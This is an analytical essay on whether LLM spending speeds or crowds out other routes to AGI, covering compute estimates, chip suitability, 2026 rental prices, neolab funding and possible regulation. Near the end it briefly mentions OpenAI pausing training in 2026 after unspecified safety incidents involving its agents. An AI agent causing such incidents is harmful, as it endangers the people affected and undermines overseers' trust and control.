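Byrnes's 75% figure is about running an AGI, and he says less about training one. He points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. One estimate he cites puts the corresponding ratio for LLMs at several hundred million. He later gives a figure of a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2×10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 more than seven years at the speed he quotes. He thinks training on one gaming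 card might take "many months", but that would require less computation or faster, less precise arithmetic. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which at full speed would complete 2×10²² FLOP in about three weeks and cost about $15,000 at October's rental prices.

If Byrnes is right, new data centres will hardly affect when somebody discovers the method. He thinks the bottleneck is researchers who experiment with toy models, and they don't need a data centre for that. Many start-ups could afford even Cannell's 1,000 chips, which would cost about $920,000 to rent for two weeks if they were H100s.

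The data centres would matter much more after the discovery than before it. By Byrnes's upper limit, one H100 could run ten human-level AGIs, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run a million. He expects the world to already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions when the method arrives. Further LLM scaling would increase that number, so the new method could change the world faster, but it would not make the method arrive sooner.

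In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt expects large clusters to matter earlier. He suggests that the first version of a new method might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's computing. That would be 3×10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than today's largest training runs use. If better algorithms then cut the requirement to a third every year, as they have for LLMs, it would take more than six years to fall to a single lifetime's computing. A laboratory with a huge data centre could therefore have AGI about six years before a university with a few dozen chips.

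Under the same assumptions, if the first version needs much more computing than today's largest training runs, each tenfold increase in available computing brings AGI about two years closer. Further scaling could then help significantly through hardware alone, even if LLMs contributed no ideas or code. This would require a laboratory willing to devote a large part of its computing to an unproven method.

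### Methods that suit the chips

Deep learning had its breakthrough on chips whose development gamers had paid for. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two Nvidia gaming cards in less than a week, and it won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of deep learning's algorithms decades earlier, but that these only became competitive once more computing power was available. Spending on LLMs could help an unpopular method in the same way, by funding chips that its supporters could not have afforded to develop.

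However, AlexNet's success depended partly on luck, because graphics and neural networks both happen to need huge numbers of identical calculations at the same time. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this kind of luck the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. She argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. One of her examples is capsule networks, which Hinton helped to develop as an alternative to networks like AlexNet. Their central operation runs poorly on chips designed for ordinary neural networks, so testing them at a large scale is expensive.

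Most chips that companies buy for LLMs are still fairly general. The H100's Transformer Engine switches between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but it can speed up any network that spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications and tolerates low precision. In 2024, however, the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that can only run transformers. Nvidia's B300 is also far slower than its B200 at 64-bit arithmetic, which LLMs don't need but many brain simulators use. If chips continue to become more specialised for LLMs, each new generation will be less useful for the methods furthest from LLMs.

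World models such as JEPA should run on the chips used for language models with little trouble, since V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer. Reinforcement learning works well on these chips when the agent can practise in a simulation. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPUs to play games against itself and a few dozen to learn from them. Some robot simulators run thousands of robots at once on a single graphics chip, though others need ordinary processors.

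An agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, is much less suited to this hardware. According to figures Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a top graphics chip from around 2022 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only 10¹² bytes from memory. To run at full speed, it has to use each byte about 1,000 times. LLM training does this by applying each parameter to thousands of words at once. An agent that learns from one observation at a time uses each parameter for only a few operations before the chip has to fetch the next one, so the chip runs at less than 1% of its top speed.

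Developers could avoid this with a network small enough to fit in the chip's fastest memory. They could also run thousands of agents side by side and combine what they learn, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with real robots. Running many agents would change the method, because the system would learn from many short lives instead of one long one.

Spiking networks suit GPUs even less. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the RTX 4090 reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication, whereas activity in the brain is very sparse. If each neuron fires once a second and a simulation advances in one-millisecond steps, an average of 999 out of 1,000 neurons are silent in each step. A dense calculation includes them all anyway, so simulating 10¹⁴ synapses takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, 1,000 times as many as the spikes alone require.

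Intel's Loihi 2 chip avoids the waste by computing only when a pulse arrives. In 2024, Intel combined 1,152 of these chips into a system called Hala Point with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain. LLM developers don't fill their data centres with such chips, so a method that depends on them would benefit much less from LLM scaling. As Byrnes's calculator example suggests, researchers might avoid the need for these chips by working out what the pulses achieve and programming that directly. But they would have to understand the algorithm first, and until then they may be stuck with slow simulations.

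### Software and know-how

Researchers working on other methods can also train their models with the same software as LLM researchers. PyTorch and JAX, the two main free libraries, run the same program on one chip or many and calculate gradients automatically. JEPA and most modern RL use both features. A learning rule based on the cortex may not use gradients, but the libraries would still save its inventor from writing low-level chip code. Both libraries existed before ChatGPT, but the LLM boom has led to many improvements in them.

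Optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the parameters, transfer just as easily. Adam dates from 2014 and was used for many other networks before it became the standard choice for LLMs. A newer optimiser, Muon, became known in 2024 through a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It works on any network whose parameters form matrices, which includes most world models.

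LLM developers have also learned to keep thousands of chips working on one model. They split the model and its data across machines, combine the results and save the model regularly so that a broken chip doesn't ruin the run. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. A laboratory that scaled up JEPA would run into the same hardware failures and could use the same remedies. Experts in parallel computing will also still be around if scaling stops. Byrnes lists the need to train a large pool of them among the things that held LLMs back between 2018 and 2023 but would not hold back the next method.

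Scaling laws are harder to reuse. LLM developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict how good a large model will be. People working on other methods can copy this procedure, but they must fit their own curves. In 2022, DeepMind estimated that an LLM should learn from about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but that ratio can't be used to work out how many hours of video a world model needs. RL also lacks a score that improves as smoothly as an LLM's loss, because an agent can practise for a long time and then suddenly discover how to win. In 2023, OpenAI researchers got round this by measuring the smallest amount of computing needed to reach each score, which they found also followed fairly regular curves.

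Someone with a promising method could test early whether it improves predictably with scale. Evidence that it does would help persuade a laboratory to lend its chips. Researchers who tried to scale neural networks before 2012 had no such evidence.

### Rents in 2026

LLM companies could make computing cheaper for everyone by paying for better chips and factories, or more expensive by buying up the supply. In 2026 it has become more expensive. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), from ixbt.com, gives rental prices from the data company Silicon Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn, another data provider. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* covers the list prices of Nebius, which rents out chips.

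| Chip | Silicon Data, per hour, January to August | Ornn, change since January | Nebius, per hour, before and after 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Just under $2 to nearly $3 | +35% | $3.85 to $4.50 |
| H200 | Also rose | +160% | $4.50 to $5.40 |
| B200 | Just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 | +120% | $7.15 to $8.50 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | Not given | +65% | Not given |

The B200's rent rose by less than a fifth according to Silicon Data but more than doubled according to Ornn. The sources may cover different kinds of contract, but all of them show rents rising. Switching to newer chips saves little. A B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so at $5.65 an hour it does an hour of H100 work for about $2.50, compared with $2.74 on an H100.

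Small groups can usually save money by waiting for older chips to get cheaper, but even the six-year-old A100 now costs more to rent than it did in January. Andreessen Horowitz found rental prices 9% to 143% higher than they would be if chips lost their value evenly over six years.

Higher chip rents can cancel the benefit of coding help. In the earlier example, faster coding cut a 100-day project to 68 days, 30 of them spent on training runs. Suppose the group has a fixed daily budget for H100s and the rent rises from $2 to $2.74 an hour. The group can then rent 27% fewer chip-hours a day, so the training runs take 41 days and the whole project takes 79. The speed-up falls from 1.47 to 1.26. If the rent doubles from $2, the project takes 98 days, almost as long as the original 100.

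Higher chip rents especially affect academics, because a grant is usually a fixed sum. A $50,000 grant bought 25,000 H100-hours at $2 an hour and now buys about 18,000 at $2.74. Universities that own their chips or receive free computing avoid the higher rents, but they still have to pay current prices to expand. In the United States, a national pilot programme began giving researchers free computing in 2024.

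Researchers who need only a gaming PC can also be affected, because AI data centres compete for the same memory chips. Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling its Crucial products to consumers in order to supply larger customers, including AI companies. In October, Nebius raised its price for ordinary cloud memory by about 41% and its price for ordinary processors, which many simulators use, by 25%. Still, paying a few hundred dollars more for a PC is a much smaller obstacle than paying twice as much to rent a cluster.

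In the long run, LLM companies' spending should improve chips, but the effect so far may be modest. In 2020, Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, so that a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much each year. Genewein's estimate, given in the first section, was about 1.5 times. Over five years, these rates compound to 4 times and 7.6 times. If LLM companies' orders caused the whole difference, a dollar now buys about 1.9 times as much computing as it otherwise would. This probably overstates their effect, because Alexander's review found that Cotra's price forecast was close to what happened. By Ornn's figures, H200 and B200 rents have already risen by more than a factor of 1.9 since January.

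If scaling stopped, the chips now used to train new LLMs would become available for other work, and the price of renting chips would probably fall. Continued use of existing models might limit the fall, and Andreessen Horowitz reports that use has climbed sharply since the spring. Chip makers would also have less reason to develop faster chips. For a group that rents chips to pursue another route to AGI and hopes to succeed within a few years, lower prices now would probably matter more than faster chips later.

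## Whether investment in language models helps or crowds out other approaches

People working on other routes to AGI compete with LLM developers for money, staff and chips. The success of LLMs draws investors and students into AI, and some of them go on to back or join other approaches. But it also draws researchers, and the attention of the conferences where they publish, away from those approaches.

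If the field grows enough, alternatives to language models can gain researchers even as their share of the field shrinks. Suppose 400 of 1,000 AI researchers work on alternatives. If the field triples and the alternatives' share falls from 40% to 15%, 450 people work on them, 50 more than before. If the share falls to 10%, only 300 do.

### Money for new approaches

OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding and the launch of ChatGPT seven years later. According to Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab*, research-led start-ups known as "neolabs" have raised about seven times that in the last year. Their investors cite OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier, so the success of LLMs has directly helped the alternatives raise money. Radical Ventures has invested in several neolabs, including World Labs, which gives it a reason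 to present the boom favourably.

Many neolabs aren't trying to build AGI. Radical Ventures estimates that those pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, and that total includes money raised by teams that left the big laboratories and may be building LLMs.

LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026). Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) reports that this was the largest first major round by a European start-up. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* reports that Silver's company then raised slightly more. Sara Hooker, who wrote the "hardware lottery" essay, co-founded Adaption Labs, one of several start-ups that Fortune (2026) lists as working on continual learning. The most recent large round went to Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco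 laboratory with no product. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that its valuation has quadrupled since January.

The table shows rounds announced by 21 October 2026.

| Start-up | Date | Raised | Stated approach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Intuition | October 2025 | $134 million | World models | Observer |
| Flapping Airplanes | January 2026 | $180 million | Training with less data and computing | Stanciuc |
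| World Labs | February 2026 | $1 billion | World models of 3D spaces | Observer |
| Adaption Labs | February 2026 | $50 million | Continual learning | Fortune |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | World models (JEPA) | IO+ |
| Unreasonable Labs | March 2026 | $13.5 million | Neurosymbolic | Transformer |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | RL without human data | City AM |
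| Odyssey | June 2026 | $310 million | World models | Transformer |
| Flapping Airplanes | October 2026 | $1 billion | Training with less data and computing | Stanciuc |

The 2026 rounds total about $4.7 billion. Flourish, a start-up working on brain-inspired AI, would add about $500 million if it completed the round it was reportedly seeking in May.

The stated approaches are not very reliable. Radical Ventures lists Flapping Airplanes under energy-based models, which score whole candidate answers and search for the best one. But a Flapping Airplanes founder told Bloomberg that getting 10% more performance out of each chip would be hugely valuable. The company is rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips and plans to sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies. If those companies develop LLMs, some of the investment in Flapping Airplanes will help LLMs. Without Flapping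 Airplanes, the 2026 total falls to $3.5 billion.

Start-ups also have an incentive to adopt whichever label is attracting money. In March, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that "in six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding."

### Comparison with spending on data centres

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. That is about 155 times what the start-ups in the table raised this year, but the ratio doesn't measure how much research effort goes into LLMs relative to other approaches.

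Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and other equipment, and some of the customers who use this equipment work on alternatives to LLMs. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Silver's company will use Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Google has also invested in the company, so it may get some of that money back as rent.

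The start-ups' money also has to last for several years, so it is a poor measure of how much research they do now. AMI Labs had about a dozen researchers when it raised $1.03 billion, or about $86 million per researcher. It planned to have 50 within six months, which would quadruple its research staff without any new money.

The $4.7 billion leaves out universities and any work on alternatives inside the four big companies. It is also almost useless as evidence about brain-like AGI, because the toy-model research that Byrnes considers decisive costs very little.

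Comparing fundraising with fundraising is somewhat fairer. By Radical Ventures' count, the $15 billion raised by neolabs pursuing general intelligence is about 4% of the nearly $400 billion that the frontier laboratories have raised. But this still measures money rather than research effort, and Radical Ventures says that computing typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending. If computing takes 60% of the $4.7 billion and a researcher costs $1 million a year, the rest would pay for about 1,900 researcher-years, or 375 people for five years. That would be a substantial research programme, even though $4.7 billion looks tiny next to $725 billion.

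### Researchers who change sides

Some of those 375 people would already have worked on the alternatives. According to Kahn, Silver's company named six additional "cofounders" in September, several of them from Google DeepMind, and one of the six was Junhyuk Oh. Oh was already working on RL, as first author of the study described earlier in which meta-learning found a new RL algorithm. LeCun and Michael Rabbat, now AMI's vice president of world models, both worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta. Their moves add to research on alternatives only to the extent that they get more done at AMI than they would have at Meta.

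Other approaches gained more clearly from Louis Castricato. He was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end, according to Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). People like him bring experience of training large models, which they might not have gained without the LLM boom.

People who already worked on alternatives may still get more done after leaving a big laboratory. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation, which works on continual learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports Tworek's view that this kind of fundamental research is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI. This is first-hand evidence of crowding out, though Tworek has a start-up to promote.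 But his work on LLMs presumably also made it easier to find investors for something else, so investment in LLMs may have helped his new research too.

More than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier laboratories combined. Radical Ventures attributes this to the researchers drawn in by projects such as AlphaGo. So some of the people now raising money for alternatives to LLMs entered the field because of successes unrelated to LLMs.

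The flow of researchers to neolabs could reverse. Radical Ventures expects that if neolabs run short of money, their researchers will leave for established companies that offer ten times the pay. The same salaries may also influence what students choose to study.

### Did OpenAI set AGI back by years?

François Chollet created ARC, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy and that test whether an AI system can handle unfamiliar problems. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". His reasons were that OpenAI had caused other laboratories to stop publishing their frontier research and that excitement about LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

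Chollet did not explain how he arrived at 5 to 10 years, and most of that delay can't have happened by the time he spoke. The interview took place about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out, so the field would have lost only that much work even if all research on alternatives had stopped at the launch. His claim is therefore mainly a forecast that LLMs would keep dominating research for years, or that lost students and abandoned projects would do lasting damage. The money raised in 2026 is some evidence against the forecast.

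Chollet also said that a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. If that figure is right, the alternatives to language models now need only 0.1% of AI researchers to have as many people as the entire field had in 2015. He was probably exaggerating, but even if the field had grown only 20-fold, 5% would be enough. Chollet could answer that a larger field doesn't help a direction nobody is exploring. The question would then be whether promising directions have nobody working on them or just a small share of researchers, and his remarks don't settle this.

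His account of how research groups choose problems is more convincing. A benchmark becomes popular after one team makes some progress on it with existing methods, because other teams can then try to beat that result. Tests that the usual methods fail attract few papers. Chollet said that the big laboratories had tried ARC and published nothing because they did badly. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, knew experienced machine learning researchers who had never heard of it. For the same reason, researchers could ignore a new learning method that starts out worse than LLMs.

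Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, tried to counteract this with a competition that had a prize fund of over $1 million for progress on ARC and required winners to publish their methods. The competition was meant to encourage new ideas, but one of the strongest approaches at the time, by Jack Cole, used a modified LLM, a small model with 240 million parameters that continued to learn from each puzzle during the test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the competition, has since verified a score of 98% on the original version of ARC for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chollet was wrong to think that existing methods had reached a plateau, although LLMs may still have taken attention away from methods that AGI will need.

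The loss of openness is harder to assess. Knoop complained that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 had no technical detail, and pointed out that open publication had led to the transformer. Much of what laboratories now keep secret is probably about training LLMs and would be of limited use to someone simulating the cortex. But secrecy also hides failures, and if a laboratory published evidence that LLMs can't learn a certain kind of task, people working on alternatives could use it to win over funders.

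The damage from secrecy is also more an argument against past scaling than against further scaling. Laboratories had already become secretive by 2024, and they would have little reason to resume publishing their methods if they just stopped training larger models.

### Is AI research becoming narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure the diversity of AI research. They used a topic model, which groups papers by the words they have in common, to calculate how evenly AI papers on arXiv were spread over topics and how this changed over time. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years. Research involving private companies was less diverse than academic research and had more influence on other papers. Company researchers also specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing, at the expense of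 other AI methods.

If these trends continued, the LLM boom would be bad for unusual ideas, because it has made companies more important in AI research. But research on minor topics can grow even while diversity stagnates. If the number of papers doubles and each topic keeps its share, diversity stays the same but every topic gets twice as many papers.

The study is also a poor measure of the alternatives discussed here. The revised version dates from January 2022, before ChatGPT, so it covers the rise of deep learning but not the LLM boom. JEPA and most modern RL use deep learning, so a move from symbolic methods to either could count as narrowing. The comparison between companies and universities also doesn't show that companies caused the difference, since researchers who prefer large neural networks have good reasons to join a company with many chips.

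Klinger and colleagues also review economic models of why a field might neglect alternatives. In a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers can improve the dominant technology or work on an alternative. They have strong incentives to choose the dominant one even when society would benefit from having both. Someone who works on an alternative for twenty years will probably earn little from it if another person makes it succeed. Joshua Tenenbaum, a researcher quoted in the study, hoped his own work would become useful as backpropagation did, which was "cool math" for decades until computers were fast enough. He thought this might take another couple of decades.

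A much larger study, published in Nature in 2026 by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, found a different kind of narrowing. They used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption shrank the range of topics by 4.6%. The study covered fields such as biology and physics, so it doesn't show whether AI researchers are abandoning alternatives to LLMs. It does suggest a risk for the coding help and automated research discussed earlier. If LLMs make well-known problems with plenty of data easier to work on, researchers may produce more papers but explore fewer ideas.

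A direct test would be to count the people working on each approach before and after ChatGPT. People should be classified by their work, not just their employer, because a researcher at an LLM company may spend all her time on RL from scratch, while someone at a "world model" start-up may mostly be fine-tuning an LLM.

### Alternatives inside the large laboratories

The companies that spend most on LLMs also pay for some alternatives. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world". Later that year, Meta's new Superintelligence Labs hired Tim Brooks, who was leading that work, to build generative models. Microsoft has begun work on models that generate a video game's surroundings as someone plays. OpenAI also hired Noam Shazeer to study new architectures, although a successor to the transformer could still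 be an LLM.

This complicates Alexander's claim that frontier laboratories won't risk new paradigms while scaling works. They do research other methods. Silver, for example, led RL research at DeepMind until 2026. But nobody outside these companies knows how much computing power that research gets. Alexander could still be right if they fund small experiments but don't give an unproven method enough chips for a training run as large as those of their biggest LLMs. That would hold back methods that only become impressive at large scale, but it would matter much less for Byrnes's approach.

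A company can also support one version of an alternative to language models while discouraging another. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 over disagreements with Mark Zuckerberg about the future of AI, while Meta was hiring people to build its own world models. Brooks's task was to build generative models, which LeCun's JEPA is meant to replace. Total investment in "world models" could therefore rise while LeCun's approach lost support.

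Companies can hedge more cheaply by investing in other people's research. Google invested in Ineffable Intelligence, and GV, the venture arm of Google's parent Alphabet, invested in Flapping Airplanes. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports that Amazon joined the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD in funding Odyssey.

AMD went further in September 2026, when it agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that the start-up's team will continue its research on models and that the deal should close by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *World Labs’ Fei-Fei Li Is Worth $1.6 Billion After AMD Deal* (2026) says World Labs should benefit from AMD's computing power. That may help World Labs more than cash would, since Radical Ventures considers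 guaranteed access to computing the real constraint on neolabs.

The $8.2 billion goes to World Labs' shareholders rather than into research. World Labs had raised $1.23 billion by February, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. A sale at nearly seven times that amount may encourage investors to back other alternatives to language models. But Li will also become AMD's chief scientist, and AMD wants World Labs' expertise to help it design chips. These duties could take some of her time away from world models.

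### If investment in LLMs fell

If investors gave up on LLMs, researchers would look for other work, chips would probably become cheaper to rent, and a company with money left might try something new. But investors might also give up on AI as a whole. If total funding halved, other approaches would have to double their share to keep the same amount.

These start-ups depend partly on the LLM boom, even though their founders criticize LLMs. Nvidia has invested in the five start-ups in the table that raised the most: Flapping Airplanes, Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs, World Labs and Odyssey. Its profits come largely from selling AI chips, mostly to companies that build or run LLMs. If those companies bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have less to invest, and venture capital funds with large stakes in LLM companies could lose money at the same time.

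Start-ups that had already raised money might benefit from a crash. If AMI Labs had 50 researchers and spent $5 million a year on each, including computing, its $1.03 billion would last about four years. It could hire people from struggling LLM companies and rent their chips. A theorist who had hoped to start a similar company would find it much harder to raise money.

Two earlier AI winters, periods when funding for AI collapsed, give some support to both possibilities. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for a British research council, and Britain then cut funding for most university AI research. Neural networks, already out of fashion, gained little from the cuts. In the late 1980s, the markets for expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) and the specialised computers that ran them collapsed. This time neural networks were gaining support,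 after a 1986 paper showed how well backpropagation could train them.

LeCun joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988 and developed neural networks that read handwritten digits. AT&T earned its money from telephones, so it could pay for an unfashionable kind of AI whether or not expert systems sold. Universities and governments could fund unfashionable approaches in another AI winter, but the chip companies now backing alternatives to language models probably couldn't.

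Even with this support, neural networks took until 2012 to win over most of the field, so the end of one approach doesn't guarantee that its rival will succeed quickly. Two winters are also too few to support a general rule, and funding has changed since then. Governments provided much of the early money, whereas leading LLM companies now have tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. If investors stopped paying for larger LLMs, these companies could keep selling their existing models and put some of the income into other methods. Alexander's prediction that laboratories would try existing proposals within a few months is more plausible in that case than if a crash ruined the laboratories too.

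### If governments limited LLM training

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes warns that campaigns against LLMs could help the research he considers most dangerous. Researchers working on other routes to AGI can tell campaigners that they don't like LLMs either and present their own work as safer. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who does this kind of research already describes it in safety-related terms such as "controllability", "robustness" or "adaptability". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken.

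AMI Labs' announcement fits his description. LeBrun wrote that the company would develop applications where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". Investors or officials worried about LLMs might well find this attractive, whether or not world models turn out to be safer.

The effect of a limit would depend on what it covered. A law against training larger language models would not restrict JEPA or RL from scratch, so developers would have a strong reason to move people and chips to them. If the law instead limited the computing used in any training run, developers would have much less reason to switch to methods that need huge runs. That limit would still barely affect Byrnes's brain-like AGI, which he expects to need about 2×10²² FLOP. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would be 5,000 times higher than that. He expects that tens of thousands of organisations and people will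 be able to train such a system once the method is known, and he thinks it is hopeless to regulate researchers who experiment with toy models.

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are a poor test of Byrnes's warning. OpenAI suspended some of its RL training for two weeks in the summer and paused training of its most capable models in September, after safety incidents involving its agents. Two weeks is too short for a researcher to begin a different programme, and OpenAI presented both pauses as temporary. The boom in alternatives also began before the pauses. Flapping Airplanes raised its $1 billion a few weeks after the September pause, but it had raised $180 million in January, and AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence raised their money in the spring. Records of how OpenAI reassigned its researchers and chips during the pauses would be better evidence.

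A lasting legal limit could have a much larger effect, because companies would have time to change their plans. But it might not favour every alternative. If lawmakers responded to the 2026 incidents by restricting agents that act through software, the rules could also apply to the kind of agent Silver and Sutton want to build.
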